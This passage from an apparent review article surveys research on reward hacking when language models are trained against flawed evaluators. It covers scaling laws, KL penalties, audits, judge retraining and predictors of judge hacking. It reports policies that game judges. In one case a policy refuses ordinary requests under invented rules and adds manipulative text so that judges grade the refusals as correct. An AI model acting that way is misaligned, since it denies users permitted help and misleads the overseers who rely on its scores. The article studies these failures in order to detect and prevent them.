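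Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, in which someone with access to the correct answer labels a sample of accepted responses. Training then uses these labels to make known errors less likely and known correct responses more likely. In their experiment with a language model, the evaluator's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and this correction made correctness rise again. Audits take effort, so it makes sense to start with the highest-scoring responses, which are the most likely to have been selected because their scores were inflated.

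## What happens when a policy is trained for long against a flawed evaluator

The covariance between score and true quality shows only whether the next update helps. Over hundreds or thousands of updates, a flaw that did little harm at first can come to dominate training, as the eight invented responses show. The table gives the exact solution of the shared objective at decreasing values of β, where lowering β stands in for training longer.

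| β | KL divergence | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 6.00 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 6.55 | 4.55 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 7.32 | 4.28 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 8.29 | 3.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 8.91 | 2.21 |

Quality peaks at a KL divergence of only about 0.04, while the average score keeps rising towards 9. Once β is below about 2.7, even B and C lose probability to A.

### A definition that compares two policies

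Moya and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use an exact definition of reward hacking that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022. Write J(π) for the average score that the evaluator gives to policy π, and J*(π) for the policy's average true quality. An evaluator is hackable if there are two policies π₁ and π₂ with

J(π₂) > J(π₁) and J*(π₂) < J*(π₁)

Reward hacking occurs when training moves from a policy like π₁ to one like π₂, such as from the β = 5 policy to the β = 2 policy in the table. Because the definition compares two points in a run, a policy can be past its best but still better than it was before training. Many researchers also use the term when the score rises but quality stays flat, since the rising score is just as misleading.

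### Why quality may rise first, or never rise

Moya and colleagues work out when quality starts to fall for an evaluator that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let p be the probability that the evaluator accepts a response from the policy, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Correctness is then p(1 − q). Training raises p, but it can also raise q. If p goes from 0.50 to 0.60 while q goes from 0.20 to 0.25, correctness rises from 0.40 to 0.45. If p then goes from 0.60 to 0.65 while q goes from 0.25 to 0.40, correctness falls to 0.39. In general, correctness falls whenever

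p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

In the simulations of simple one-step decisions, the outcome depended on the starting value of q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong. When q started at 10%, score and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout the recorded training. A feedback loop partly explains this. Wrong responses contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so as they become more common, training pushes harder towards them. The loop can still weaken or reverse, because the effect of one response's update on the others also changes during training.

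A small model by Li and colleagues shows that quality can rise and then fall even when every reward is accurate. A policy chooses between doing nothing, trying to answer correctly, and being brief, with starting probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%. The attempt at a correct answer succeeds 91% of the time and is brief 10% of the time. The brief response is always brief and is correct 10% of the time. The rewards for correctness and brevity add up to an average of 1.01 for the attempt and 1.10 for the brief response. Both options beat doing nothing, so both gain probability at first, and correctness rises. Once doing nothing has little probability left to lose, the brief response gains probability from the attempt because its total reward is slightly higher. Correctness then falls, and the policy ends up always being brief.

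In other experiments, the evaluator's score rises but quality never improves. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a policy on mathematics with GRPO, using only the combined step scores of a process reward model. These scores rose during training, but an answer checker's scores stayed flat.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, saw quality decline steadily. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The reward was a simple rule that scored the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. For the smallest model (2 billion parameters), the reward rose while average quality fell to about one point below the starting policy's on a ten-point scale. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, judged the quality and classed 42.6% of the trained policy's responses as reward hacking.

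To test whether training had caused these failures, Yao and colleagues looked only at prompts on which the trained policy earned more reward than the starting one. Hacking was more common in these responses than in all responses, so the extra reward came disproportionately from bad ones. But their oracle was a language model and the reward was a crude rule, so the size of the effect may not carry over to learned evaluators.

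### The gold-model experiments of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes over a whole run. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, replaced the human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and measured the result with the gold model.

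They optimised in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty, and the other was best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

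reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e, or about 2.7, times that distance. A reinforcement learning run that follows the second formula therefore keeps some of its gains until its KL divergence is more than seven times what it was at the peak. A developer who checks only whether the final policy beats the starting one could miss a large decline.

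Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. It then predicted results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The other formula cannot hold near the start of training, because its slope at zero is infinite.

The size of the policy had little effect on the point of decline. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. However, divergence was a poor way to compare PPO with best-of-n, since PPO used far more of it for the same gain. Changes in a policy that are unrelated to the reward can also add to the divergence.

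The fall in gold score also means that the small reward models' errors were systematic or had heavier tails than a normal distribution, because independent, normally distributed errors never reverse a gain in quality. The gold model came from the same GPT-3 family as the small ones, so the experiment could not detect errors they all shared.

### The same decline without a reward model in the loss

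In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and other researchers found a similar decline with DPO, even though it does not train against a separate reward model. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC, another loss on preference pairs, and used GPT-4's judgments of the responses as the gold standard. As the KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

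Two known properties of DPO make the decline less surprising. Training can keep widening the margins on a limited set of labels, and likelihood displacement can move probability to responses that no label covers.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for length. This changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models allowed less KL divergence, relied more on simple features such as length.

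### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data led to higher gold scores, but they could not find a clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their simplified model, the true quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, no policy can improve average quality by more than

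σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The term with M comes from a simple count. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of N normally distributed values is roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average. The labels say nothing about the remaining responses. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise the limit.

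Adding comparisons therefore raises the limit slowly. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it from about 4.4σ to 4.9σ, or by 11%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that a developer should let the allowed KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A fixed allowance would be too strict for a reward model trained on many comparisons and too loose for one trained on few.

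The formula was tested with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and three smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, all between responses from the reference policy. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and formulas that grew linearly or with the square root of the number of comparisons fitted worse. However, the tests used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the policy's probabilities, so they do not show that GRPO follows the same curve. The formula explains why gains stop, but not why quality then falls.

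### Training for 1,200 steps against a judge

Liu and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design to test GRPO against language-model judges. They trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 grades from gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold standard. The judges supplied the rewards for three instruction-tuned policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The policies trained for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 other prompts, with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. Liu and colleagues then compared the training judge's grades with gpt-oss-120b's on 1,000 held-out prompts.

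| Judge used in training | Grade from that judge | Grade from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 1.7B to 14B | Rises, usually to the maximum of 9 | Severe decline by the end, later with larger judges |
| Reasoning, 1.7B | Rises to a very high level | Declines, but less severely |
| Reasoning, 4B and 8B | Rises almost to the maximum | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 4B and 8B, without learning from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | Rises to a high level | Declines |
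| No reasoning, 14B, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | Rises to a high level | Declines |

Training against judges that graded without reasoning reproduced the old result with newer models, a different algorithm and a different kind of evaluator. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

In the third row, where the judges were reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold grade rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Going by the grades alone, these judges seem to solve the problem, and a developer would have concluded that the policies had become very good.

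Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy that had trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In every one, the policy refused an ordinary request, justified the refusal with an invented rule, and added text that led the judge to grade the refusal as correct. The judge's instructions already said to give very poor grades to responses written to manipulate the score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this behaviour, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

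The same policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that uses a different judge and different prompts, and compares responses instead of grading them. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time. This beat Gemini 2.5's 85.2% and was close to the 92.4% of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy scored a more ordinary 39.1%. A Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, partly by misleading GPT-4.1 about what the user had asked for.

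The other two policies did not reach this level on Arena-Hard, so the benchmark result depends on the starting model. It still shows that an 8-billion-parameter policy can find weaknesses in much stronger judges without training against them.

### When the gold standard has the same weakness

Researchers using a gold model detect reward hacking by looking for a gap between its scores and the evaluator's. In Liu and colleagues' runs with the larger reasoning judges, both scores were wrong in the same direction, so no gap appeared. This method detects only errors that the gold model does not share with the evaluator.

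The judges' training may have contributed to this. The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards. A policy that learned to fool these judges would then also fool gpt-oss-120b. This fits the fourth row of the table, where the gold grade fell when judges of the same sizes had not been trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. But imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which the judges had never imitated.

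Greater strength therefore does not make a model an independent check. In this case, reading a few dozen responses would have exposed the problem, as would a program that counted refusals. Yao and colleagues tracked the refusal rate in their experiments for a similar reason. Such counts catch only behaviours someone thought to count, so they complement reading the responses but cannot replace it.

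Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, a task with exactly one right answer. The evaluator checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a misleading hint, and copying it produced a wrong answer that passed the check. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers the evaluator accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

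These figures are averages over five runs. The experiment used a very small model and a rule-based check, and was designed to make hacking easy. Before GRPO, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included accepted errors, so about 56% of accepted responses were already wrong when GRPO began. The experiment shows how complete the failure can be, but not how often such failures occur in ordinary training.

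### KL penalties

A large enough KL penalty would keep the policy at the reference model, so the practical question is whether a run with the penalty reaches higher quality than an unpenalized run stopped at the same KL divergence.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence, whatever the strength of the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the small reward model's score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

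Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with their 14-billion-parameter judge that graded without reasoning, and saw similar reward hacking each time. They tested only one judge and one policy, Llama-3.1-8B. A large enough weight would have restrained the policy, but it would also have limited useful changes.

Even a small KL budget may not prevent harm. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour while staying within it. In the invented example, a limit as low as 0.3 would still let average quality fall below its starting level. Aouad and colleagues give a formula for how the limit should grow with the amount of data, but a developer still needs an outside measure of quality to set its actual value.

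### Stopping early, and correcting, with outside labels

If quality rises and then falls, the best policy occurs partway through the run. A developer can save the policy at regular intervals, have people compare responses from the saved versions, and keep the best one. These judgments must come from outside the evaluator, unlike the length-normalised reward that Lanchantin and colleagues used to choose among saved policies.

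Small declines take many labels to detect. With 400 comparisons between two versions of a policy, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a difference of five points is barely detectable. If the developer compares many saved versions on the same small set of prompts, the winner's score will also be partly due to luck, like that of the top response in best-of-n selection.

Tests with an answer key can reveal reward hacking with less effort. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes reward hacking with a reward model for helpfulness. The policy learned to produce responses that the reward model rated highly, but its performance on complex reasoning tasks dropped. The drop showed that something had gone wrong, even though those tasks don't measure helpfulness. Such tests can miss reward hacking that doesn't affect reasoning.

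Stopping early cannot help when quality never rises, because the best policy is the one from before training. Outside labels can still help if they are used to change the updates. Moya and colleagues' audit correction lowers the probability of accepted responses that an auditor has labelled wrong, after removing any part of the change that would alter the overall acceptance rate. Because that rate stays fixed and the evaluator in their theory accepts every correct response, any probability taken from wrong accepted responses must go to correct ones.

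On the digit task, this correction raised correctness from 2.2% to 97.2% when audits covered every accepted response, and to 95.2% when they covered a quarter. But the audit labels were always right, and mistakes in them would weaken the correction. If the evaluator also rejects correct responses, overall correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer. Both problems are likely on open-ended prompts, where people often disagree about which response is better.

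### Fewer steps on learned rewards

DeepSeek limited its use of learned rewards in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the company first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with only rule-based rewards for correct answers and format. It then trained the full DeepSeek-R1 in alternating stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last stage of reinforcement learning, alongside rule-based rewards for reasoning. The survey argues that this was feasible only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning reliable.

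This order fits the results of the long runs. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so halving the steps would cut the divergence to about a quarter. In Liu and colleagues' runs with the larger reasoning judges, the sudden rise came after 700 to 1,000 steps, so the policy might never have found the exploit in a much shorter run. Such a run would also have ended while the gold grade was improving only slowly.

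The safe number of steps depends on the policy, the evaluator and the size of each update. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline in Liu and colleagues' experiments, while 20 rounds were enough to destroy correctness on the digit task. DeepSeek's limit shows how one leading laboratory handled the risk, but the company's own account does not separate the limit's effect from that of the rest of the training recipe.

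### Retraining the evaluator on new responses

A developer can also sample responses from the current policy, have people or another trusted source label them, and train the evaluator on them before resuming the policy's training. If the policy had begun to write many responses like A, training the evaluator on labels that rank H above A would lower A's score.

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that tested a version of this. Researchers searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong responses, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten GRPO runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so much of the improvement came from preventing a few runs from collapsing. Across two datasets, fine-tuning the judge prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused.

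A new search then found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so the retraining had removed the weaknesses the researchers knew about but left others. Something similar happened to Liu and colleagues. After preliminary runs produced manipulative responses, they added rules to their judge's instructions, but the policies in the main experiment learned another way to get around the rules.

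Retraining the evaluator therefore has to continue as long as the policy trains, which takes labels and compute. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, reports that DeepSeek dropped process reward models partly because of this burden. DeepSeek had concluded that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and would need its own retraining pipeline.

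The new labels also have to be more accurate than the evaluator's own judgments. If gpt-oss-120b had labelled the manipulative refusals for Liu and colleagues, it would have marked them as good, and retraining on those labels would have reinforced the judge's mistake.

### Anchoring to checkable rewards

When an answer key or a set of tests exists, a developer can give it priority over the learned evaluator. Li and colleagues do this with a gate that counts a second reward only when the answer is correct. Giving the second reward a small weight is less reliable. In their experiments, a lower weight only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

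Agrawal and colleagues use a different gate. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, only the answer checker determines the advantages. If every answer is wrong, the checker gives GRPO nothing to learn from, so the process reward model scores the individual steps instead. Compared with GRPO on the checker alone, this improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. It also reduced the reward hacking they had seen when the process reward model supplied the whole reward.

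This gate often relies on the learned evaluator. Before training, the smaller model's sampled answers were all wrong on 46% of the prompts in one mathematics dataset and on 83% in a harder one. Agrawal and colleagues also found that the process reward model's scores matched correctness less well on harder problems, so the gate uses the reward model mainly where it is least accurate. The risk is limited because the gate returns to the checker on any prompt as soon as the policy finds one right answer.

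A learned evaluator can also recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi describe a method in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecks only those answers. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each step take 6% longer. The model can accept correct answers that the checker rejected for their unusual format, but whenever it accepts a wrong answer, the policy is rewarded for it. The method's false-positive rate is not known.

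Checkable rewards also have flaws. When Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for the format of its answers to questions about charts, the reward rose to 4.7 times its original level, but accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. A stricter check can prevent this. Gupta and Joshi cite work on logic puzzles in which the results of a verifier that also tested the structure of the solution matched true correctness almost exactly.

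Yao and colleagues got better results from rewards that compared responses with reference answers than from the rule that favoured refusals. With reference answers, average quality improved at every model size tested. On 54.9% of prompts, even the 32-billion-parameter model trained under the earlier rule gave a worse response than it had before training, and reference answers cut this to 26.4%. The comparison looked for keywords from the reference, so a response could match it and still misdescribe the image. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence increased hacking. Using a vision-language model to judge the evidence by its meaning reduced hacking, but it also put a learned evaluator back into the reward.

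## What predicts how well an evaluator will serve in training

Reward hacking often becomes visible only after training has changed the policy and used the compute. Developers would rather choose a good evaluator before training, and they usually judge candidates by their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses with known labels.

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

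*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users. In five of its six domains, the evaluator must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing earns 25%. The sixth contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The evaluator should score the right answers about equally and all of them above the wrong ones.

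In one test of what the benchmark score predicts, a language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets, and each of 113 reward models picked the one it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

Benchmark scores were much weaker predictors of performance after training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training and about 60 after training with any reasonably good reward model. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. The comparison used the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so it doesn't show whether performance declined later in training.

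Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did much worse than this. Results dropped when the reward model and the policy had different starting models, even if both descended from Llama 3.1, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train their own from the policy's starting model, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself.

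*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with DPO and human judges. Nine reward models each scored the same 128,000 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the chosen response was the highest-scoring one, and the rejected response came from a random position in the ranking. Offline DPO on each reward model's pairs produced a policy, and visitors to the Chatbot Arena website compared the policies in 12,190 blind votes.

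The best policy was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error. A more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. InternLM2-20B was slightly better than InternLM2-7B at picking correct answers to checkable problems (63% against 60%), but the policy trained with it was rated 1173, compared with 1204 for the smaller model's policy.

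Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on individual human preferences predicted the final rating better than the other measures they compared, with a correlation of about 0.77. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted the rating slightly better than its average accuracy did, which they suggest is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the final rating.

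Nine reward models are too few to settle which measure is best. A correlation of 0.77 from nine cases has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the best of many measures will look better than it is. Frick and colleagues also picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so those scores varied too little to be of much use for prediction. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence that a better RewardBench score does harm.

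### Spread among the policy's own responses

Benchmarks often mix responses from many models (20 in RewardBench 2), so the good and bad responses can differ widely. A policy learns from differences among its own responses, which may be much smaller. If the evaluator's errors are random with standard deviation σ, as in the earlier formula for reversed pairs, it orders 98% of pairs correctly when the true gap between responses is 3σ, but only 64% when the gap is 0.5σ.

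In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin and other researchers add a second requirement. Besides ordering responses correctly, the evaluator has to give sufficiently different scores to the responses that the policy writes for one prompt. The reason is visible in how gradient training changes a policy that has a separate parameter for every response. Without the KL penalty, the probability of response y changes at a rate proportional to

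π(y) · [ π(y) ( r(y) − r̄ ) − Σ π(y′)² ( r(y′) − r̄ ) ]

where r̄ is the policy's average score and the sum runs over all responses y′. Every term contains the difference between a score and the average. If all the differences are ten times smaller, training is ten times slower, even though the evaluator still ranks the responses in the same order.

The covariance between score and true quality combines both requirements:

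Cov(r, q) = ρ · σ_r · σ_q

Here ρ is the correlation between score and quality among the policy's own responses, and σ_r and σ_q are the standard deviations of score and quality. An evaluator with ρ = 0.9 and σ_r = 0.1 gives a covariance of 0.09 σ_q. One with ρ = 0.5 and σ_r = 1 gives 0.5 σ_q, so the less accurate evaluator initially improves the policy more than five times as fast.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes σ_r, so the evaluator with the higher correlation does better. But a narrow spread of scores can still be a problem, because the division also magnifies any noise in them.

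The same evaluator can suit one policy and harm another, because all these quantities depend on the policy's responses. When all eight invented responses are equally likely, the covariance is +0.63. A policy that writes only B to G, again with equal probability, has a covariance of +1.83, because the evaluator makes no ordering errors among them. A stronger policy that writes only A, B and C has a better average response than the other two, but its covariance is −2.44 because the evaluator's one large mistake now outweighs everything it gets right.

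This dependence may help explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results from reward models with a different starting model, but they did not isolate the cause.

### Picking from a growing number of candidates

A developer can stress-test an evaluator by having it pick from more and more responses, which doesn't require training a policy. Jiang and colleagues did this with 100 requests from WildBench, a collection of real user prompts. Each evaluator picked one response from the first N candidates, and a leading language model graded the pick using WildBench's rubrics.

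Picks by Rubric-RM and the Skywork reward model began to get worse after N = 8, while Rubric-ARROW's stayed close to the best candidate available. Rubric-RM's average on the evaluator benchmarks was only 3.0 points below Rubric-ARROW's, which understated this difference. However, the test used few prompts, and a language model gave the final grades, so the test would miss any flaw that the grading model shared with Rubric-ARROW.

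The test also covers only the smaller shifts in distribution that occur early in training. Picking the best of N responses shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.2 for N = 8 and 2.5 for N = 32. Frick and colleagues consider 32 candidates comparable to PPO, but training without a KL penalty can shift the distribution much further. In their DPO experiment, an evaluator's accuracy on human preferences predicted the policies' ratings better than the quality of its picks among up to 32 candidates did.

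### Twelve combinations of policy and judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested which properties of a judge, measured before training, are associated with later reward hacking. Wang used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The policies were paired with eight judges in 12 combinations, each run with two to four random seeds. The judge received the problem and the proposed solution, but no reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward increased with the probability the judge assigned to "Yes" relative to "No".

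Before training, the two policies solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems when they always chose the most likely token. Averaged over seeds, the largest gain from any combination at any point in training was 3.7 percentage points. Meanwhile, the judges accepted more and more answers. Under a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Under the smallest judge for that policy, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, accuracy fell to 2%.

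Accuracy on the policies' random samples rose early in training. For the larger policy under the same judge, it rose by 0.23 in 50 steps, mostly because the policy became more consistent in giving answers it already favoured. Its accuracy when it always chose the most likely token rose by only 0.035, which could be chance.

To test whether the judges caused the flat results, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. After 150 steps, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 0.054 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.096). The smaller policy's gain of 0.022 could have been chance. This suggests that the judges' rewards caused the larger policy's flat results, but the smaller policy may have been unable to learn much from this recipe with any reward.

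Wang measured the depth of the hacking by setting a threshold for each combination at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. If FPR₀ is the share of wrong answers above the threshold before training and FPR is the share later on, the fooled fraction is

h = ( FPR − FPR₀ ) / ( 1 − FPR₀ )

It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. The depth is its average over steps 101 to 150.

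The best-supported predictor of depth was the judge's initial AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wang computed it on the starting policy's answers. Across the 12 combinations, AUC and depth had a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Better judges tended to be harder to fool, but size alone did not determine how hard. With the smaller policy, depth was 0.37 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.85 for an OLMo judge of the same size.

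### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

These results could be explained by the judge's own ability or by how much more capable it is than the policy. Either could determine how quickly and how severely the policy hacks the judge. If the gap matters, a stronger policy would find flaws in the same judge sooner. Wang cites work by Kenton and colleagues in which judge hacking became worse when the judge was weaker than the policy.

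Wang defined the gap as logit(AUC) minus logit(policy accuracy). The logit function, logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ), puts both on an unbounded scale. The table below gives the six combinations with Qwen2.5 judges. The last two columns show when the fooled fraction reached one half and its average over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Gap | Steps to one half | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
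| 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 2.75 | 192 (estimated) | 0.37 |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.29 | 21 | 0.97 |
| 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |
| 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |

The smaller policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter judge in 26 steps, while the larger policy took 90 steps to fool the 7-billion-parameter judge. The smaller policy's hacking was also twice as severe. If the gap decided the outcome, the smaller policy should have taken longer, because its gap was 2.40 and the larger policy's was 1.49. Wang had picked this comparison before running the 3-billion-parameter judge, along with a second one that also contradicted the gap account. The threshold of 0.5 for counting a judge as fooled exaggerates the difference slightly, because hacking of the 7-billion-parameter judge levelled off just below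 it. With a threshold of 0.3, the smaller policy was still 2.6 times as fast.

Even so, the 12 combinations cannot separate the accounts statistically. For any one policy, the gap is logit(AUC) minus a constant, so AUC and the gap rank the judges in the same order. Only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish AUC from the gap, and the policies may differ in other ways that matter. The correlation with depth was −0.69 for AUC and −0.30 for the gap, but the confidence interval for the difference reaches zero. For speed, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Training more policies of different ability against the same judges would be a much better test.

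Only one judge was smaller than its policy. It showed no sign of an added gap effect compared with the weakest Qwen2.5 judge, but it came from a different model family and solved the problems about as well as the policy. Wang's experiments therefore provide little evidence about a policy that is clearly more capable than its judge.

Wang also tried to find a better predictor than AUC. The best of eight candidates had a rank correlation of 0.95 with depth in the first eight combinations, against 0.76 for AUC. On three new judges, this candidate predicted depth with an average error of 0.19, twice AUC's 0.095, and ranked two of them in the wrong order. Three judges are too few to show that AUC is better, but the result is a reason to distrust a predictor tested only on the data used to choose it. Wang directed the project alone, and an AI agent ran the computations and wrote the manuscript,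 so independent replication would be especially useful.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

An evaluator's accuracy does not indicate which of its flaws a policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from exposure, which is how often the starting policy produces a flawed pattern multiplied by how often the evaluator accepts it. A pattern earns no reward if the policy never produces it or the evaluator always rejects it.

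The study examined 14 patterns of text that contain no real solution to a mathematics problem but that some judges mark as correct. It measured the false-positive rate by submitting each pattern as the answer to 471 problems. It measured each pattern's frequency by sampling 4,000 responses from each starting policy for each set of prompts, about 5% as many as in one training run. Each GRPO step used 256 responses, so the expected number of rewarded responses per step was the false-positive rate times the frequency times 256.

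The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote these patterns on its own (19 of 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples that included them. Each pattern appeared in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares so that every pattern had each share once. This let them change a pattern's frequency without changing how the judge responded to it.

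They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges, all of which saw the reference answer. In 12 of the runs, the policy exploited a pattern, and the first pattern it exploited always had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest frequency in two. In five runs, it had the highest value on neither of these two factors.

A judge's accuracy on the policy's normal answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate, but the policy exploited it in only one of three runs. The fine-tuned judge accepted some of the patterns far more often, but these patterns were too rare to affect its accuracy. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues' judges could agree closely with the gold standard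 on stored responses and still fail in training.

Six further runs tested the product more directly. Each starting policy had only two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues chose them so that exposure disagreed with one of the two factors, and recorded their predictions before training. The table shows two of these runs.

| Run | Pattern | Frequency | False-positive rate | Exposure per step | Exploited first |
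|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More frequent | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | More readily accepted | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | More frequent | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |
| 2 | More readily accepted | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |

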